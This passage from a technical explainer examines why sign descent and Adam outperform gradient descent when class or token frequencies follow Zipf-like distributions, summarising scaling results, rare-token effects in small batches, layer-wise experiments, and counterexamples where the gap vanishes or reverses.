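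They also proved a result for a simplified problem in which all examples of a class have the same input and each class has its own separate input. Time is continuous, as if the steps were infinitely small. Under gradient descent, the loss on class $k$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/(\pi_k t)$, so a class that is a thousand times as rare takes a thousand times as long. Under sign descent, the score of the right class rises at speed 1 while all the other scores fall at speed 1, which makes the loss

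$$\ln\!\big(1 + (c-1)\,e^{-2t}\big)$$

for every class, whatever its frequency. With 10,000 classes, it falls from 9.2 to below 0.01 by $t = 7$. The set-up favours sign descent because each input lines up with its own weights, and gradient descent could solve the problem in a single enormous step.

### How the cost grows with the vocabulary

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out how many more steps training needs as the vocabulary grows. Their model predicts the next token from the current one alone, and full-batch training minimizes its squared error. The $k$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/k^\alpha$, and the same holds among the tokens that follow any given token. Zipf's law is the case $\alpha = 1$.

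For gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, the share of the removable loss that remains after $t$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \pi_k\,(1-\eta\,\pi_k)^{2t} .$$

The first factor is how much token $k$ matters, and the second is how much of it the model has yet to learn. The table gives the sum under Zipf's law, with the learning rate set so that the model learns the most frequent token in one step.

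| Vocabulary | Steps to remove half the loss | Steps to remove 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 67 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 210 | 77,000 |

In the limit of a large vocabulary size $d$, the number of steps needed to reduce the loss to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial value grows as $d^{\,1-\varepsilon}$. Removing nearly all of the loss therefore takes almost ten times as many steps when the vocabulary is ten times as large.

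In sign descent, frequency doesn't affect speed, but with a fixed step $\eta$, each weight ends up oscillating around its best value by about $\eta$. Each current token has $d$ weights, one for every possible next token, so the oscillations leave an error of about $d\eta^2$. A smaller $\eta$ would reduce this error, but the weights furthest from their best values must reach them within the planned $T$ steps, so $\eta$ has to be roughly $1/T$. The error is then about $d/T^2$, and keeping it small takes about $\sqrt d$ steps.

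Kunstner and Bach found that the better method depends on the exponent:

| Exponent | Steps for gradient descent | Steps for sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| α below ½ | $d^{\alpha}$ | constant |
| α between ½ and 1 | $d^{\alpha}$ | $\sqrt d$ |
| α = 1 (Zipf's law) | $d^{\,1-\varepsilon}$ | $\sqrt d$ |
| α above 1 | constant | $\sqrt d$ |

Gradient descent does worst at an intermediate level of imbalance. When $\alpha$ is well above 1, rare words are so rare that they contribute little to the loss, and gradient descent scales better than sign descent. When $\alpha$ is small, rare words matter to the loss but are not much rarer than the others. Text falls in between, where rare words are slow to learn and there are enough of them to matter to the loss.

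In the 2026 Lund talk, Kunstner summarized the result as a hundredfold speed-up for a vocabulary of 10,000. That figure is the ratio of $d$ to $\sqrt d$, so it compares growth rates, not actual step counts. At $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$, gradient descent also needs about $\sqrt d$ steps, so sign descent scales better only if training has to remove more than half of the loss.

Kunstner and Bach checked the predictions by fitting the linear model to OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, with increasing vocabulary sizes. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to $d$ for gradient descent and to $\sqrt d$ for sign descent. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use, gradient descent still appeared to need about $d$ steps, while sign descent needed about the same number for every vocabulary size. They did not prove the cross-entropy result.

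### A language model that ignores context

In *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (December 2025, revised 2026), Yadav, Xie and Li simplified a one-layer transformer until little remained except the softmax and the cross-entropy loss. They trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, and compared signSGD with SGD after each step. First they trained only the prediction layer. Then they removed attention, so the model saw only the current token. Finally, they gave every token the same embedding, so the model could learn only how common each token is. SignSGD beat SGD after every step, and it still did when they replaced batches with exact gradients.

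The final model has one score $\theta_k$ per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $q_k$. The gradient for token $k$ is $q_k - p_k$, where $p_k$ is the token's true frequency. In this example, the true frequencies of 10,000 tokens follow Zipf's law, and every $q_k$ starts at 0.0001. The most frequent token has a true frequency of about 0.102, so its gradient is about −0.102. The rarest has a true frequency of about 0.00001, so its gradient is about 0.00009.

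To show that gradient descent must be slow, Yadav and colleagues compared pairs of tokens, such as those ranked 5,000 and 10,000 by frequency. The first should end up twice as likely, so the gap between their scores must grow from 0 to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. But the gap grows per step by at most the learning rate times the difference between the true frequencies, which is 0.00001. With a learning rate of 2, that takes at least 34,000 steps. Sign descent at first lowers both scores by the full learning rate at each step. The more common token soon reaches the right probability, and the other token's score keeps falling until its probability is right too.

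They turned this into a lower bound. With a fixed learning rate, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size $d$, as long as the target error is small. Increasing the learning rate with the vocabulary doesn't help much, because gradient descent becomes unstable near the minimum once the rate exceeds roughly $\log d$. For sign descent with a suitable step size, they proved that the error after $T$ steps is at most

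$$\frac{(\ln d)^2\,\ln T}{4T} .$$

This guarantees an error of 0.1 after about 1,560 steps with 10,000 tokens, and after about 2,600 with 100,000.

They have not proved that sign descent beats normalized gradient descent, although it did so in their experiments. The error bound for normalized gradient descent, $2d\ln T/T$, is much higher, but the method might do better than this upper bound. A lower bound is difficult to prove because the method can overshoot, learning the proportions between rare tokens, then losing them and learning them again.

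The proof also leaves out Adam, which beats gradient descent on this model too. No one has yet proved why, even though the model only counts words. Xie and colleagues used a smoothness constant to explain Adam's advantage on GPT-2, and on a weighted quadratic with Zipf weights, the constant correctly predicts that Adam does better. But in this model softmax links all the scores, which makes the constant for Adam so large that Adam's guarantee is no better than gradient descent's.

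### Rare words in small batches

Most rare tokens are absent from most small batches, which changes how much equal steps can help. Suppose one token in a million is a particular rare word and each batch contains 10,000 tokens. The word appears in about 1% of batches. The gradient for its row in the prediction layer is about 1/10,000 in those batches and close to zero in the others. The average gradient is a millionth, but the root mean square is ten times as large. SGD's average step is therefore a millionth of the learning rate, while RMSprop's average step, with a long memory, is a tenth of it.

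*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on such gradients that fits this calculation. For a token of frequency $q$ and a batch of $B$ tokens, one term in the bound on the average squared gradient is proportional to $q/B$. If that term dominates, normalized steps average about $\sqrt{qB}$ times the learning rate. Larger batches therefore help Adam learn rare words in fewer steps, until the words appear in nearly every batch, but they don't change SGD's average step.

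This agrees with what Srećković and colleagues found in language models. At large batch sizes, the gap between SGD and Adam was widest on rare tokens, but at small batch sizes SGD handled them adequately. Whether class imbalance produces a gap therefore depends on the training conditions. In the context-free model of Yadav and colleagues, signSGD did worse than SGD with batches of 64 and 1,024 tokens and better with batches of 32,768. For a large, fixed amount of data, their best guarantee for SGD, at a batch size of 1, is also stronger than the one for signSGD.

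Equal steps can even harm the rarest words. Suppose a token appears in one batch in a thousand, and RMSprop uses $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Whenever the token is absent, its score has a tiny gradient that lowers its probability. About 200 batches after the token's last appearance, the large gradient it produced has almost no effect on $v$, so RMSprop turns the tiny gradients into nearly full-sized steps. RMSprop takes hundreds of these steps before the token returns, and then a single step of at most about $4.5\eta$ raises its score. The sign rule went the wrong way for the same reason in the example with gradients of +10 and −1.

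*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) measured the effect in a small language model trained on artificial data with Zipf-like frequencies. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, Adam typically gave rare tokens only about 7% of the probability they should have had, and AdamW about 11%. SGD's predictions were closest to the true probabilities overall. The result shows that making steps equal helps with rare words only if the denominator averages over enough past steps. It doesn't show that SGD would do better on real text.

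### Where in the network the imbalance matters

In all the simplified models, the problem arises in the prediction layer, where Zhao and colleagues had already found that each token needs its own learning rate. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues measured how much that layer contributes in a GPT-style model with 50 million weights by using Adam on some layers and SGD on the rest. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for each combination.

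| Layers trained with Adam | Final loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalization | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embeddings | 3.891 | 33% |
| Prediction layer | 3.780 | 69% |
| Prediction layer and normalization | 3.737 | 83% |
| All three | 3.719 | 88% |
| All layers | 3.683 | 100% |

Most of the gap comes from the prediction layer, as we would expect if class imbalance is the cause. The embeddings also matter, probably for a similar reason. A token's embedding gets a direct signal only when the token appears in the input, so rare tokens have small average gradients there too.

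The remaining 12% must come from other layers, whose weights don't belong to particular words. Kunstner and colleagues suggested that phrases and grammatical rules may also have very unequal frequencies, which could make gradients uneven inside the network. In the 2026 talk, Kunstner hypothesized more specifically that gradients from different examples form clusters of very unequal size. In the first and last layers, words correspond to rows or columns of weights, so Adam can correct for imbalance between words. Whether imbalance inside the network corresponds to individual weights in a similar way is an open question.

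### Imbalance without a gap, and a gap without imbalance

Kunstner and colleagues found cases where class imbalance causes no difficulty, and they don't claim it is the only cause of Adam's lead. If all the inputs are at right angles to one another, the model learns each example separately, so a common class gains no advantage from having more examples. In the linear model, random inputs centred on zero were close enough to this case that gradient descent learned rare classes as fast as common ones. When the inputs were centred on 1, they overlapped, and gradient descent learned rare classes more slowly. A transformer's internal states also overlap, especially in deeper layers.

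Gradient descent also learns the rare classes eventually. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model for 80 passes over the same short stories, SGD was slower than Adam but also brought the training loss close to zero. In a single pass over web text, SGD stayed behind Adam. Large language models are usually trained on most of their data only once or a few times, so SGD's slow start would last for much of their training.

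The same researchers also varied the data and the network separately, and found that Adam beat SGD on two tasks without class imbalance. In the first, they trained a GPT-style model on the human genome, one letter at a time. The vocabulary had five tokens, and the four DNA bases were almost equally common, but SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. In the second, they trained a transformer to predict a numerical property of molecules, a task with no classes, and SGD's error was about 20% higher.

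The genome result is weaker evidence against the frequency account than it seems. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the letters into longer tokens, the token frequencies became Zipf-like. A model that reads single letters has to learn the same sequences, so many of the patterns it learns may still be rare, even though the letters its output layer predicts are not.

Other results show that imbalanced classes don't guarantee a lead for Adam. In the earlier comparison, SGD beat Adam on ImageNet-21K, which has 19,167 classes with Zipf-like frequencies. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 2024 experiment on the imbalanced ImageNet subset. With the original image transformer, Adam's training loss was 0.183 lower than SGD's. With a modernized transformer and gradient clipping, Adam's lead shrank to 0.012, and SGD was ahead for most of training. They changed several things at once, so the experiment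 doesn't show which change helped SGD most.

A further experiment kept the data fixed. Zhang and colleagues started with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K and added design features from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, one after another:

| Network | SGD's final loss compared with Adam's |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13% lower |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 7% lower |
| Also GELU, a smoother activation function | 0.5% higher |
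| Also depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately | 12% higher |
| ConvNeXt | 16% higher |

The classes were equally imbalanced in every row, so the design of the network alone can reverse the ranking.

In most combinations of data and network, SGD did better at small batch sizes and Adam at large ones, but the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied widely. Adam did better on the genome even at a batch size of 1, while SGD still did better at 65,536 with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K.

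Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing error bounds for normalized SGD and a sign method, both with momentum. If the curvature along the $j$th steepest direction is proportional to $1/j^{\beta}$, normalized SGD has the better bound at every batch size when β is below ⅔. Above ⅔, the sign method does better, either at every batch size or once batches are large enough. Zipf's law gives β = 1 in the simple quadratic model of word frequencies, so the bounds favour equal steps there when batches are large.
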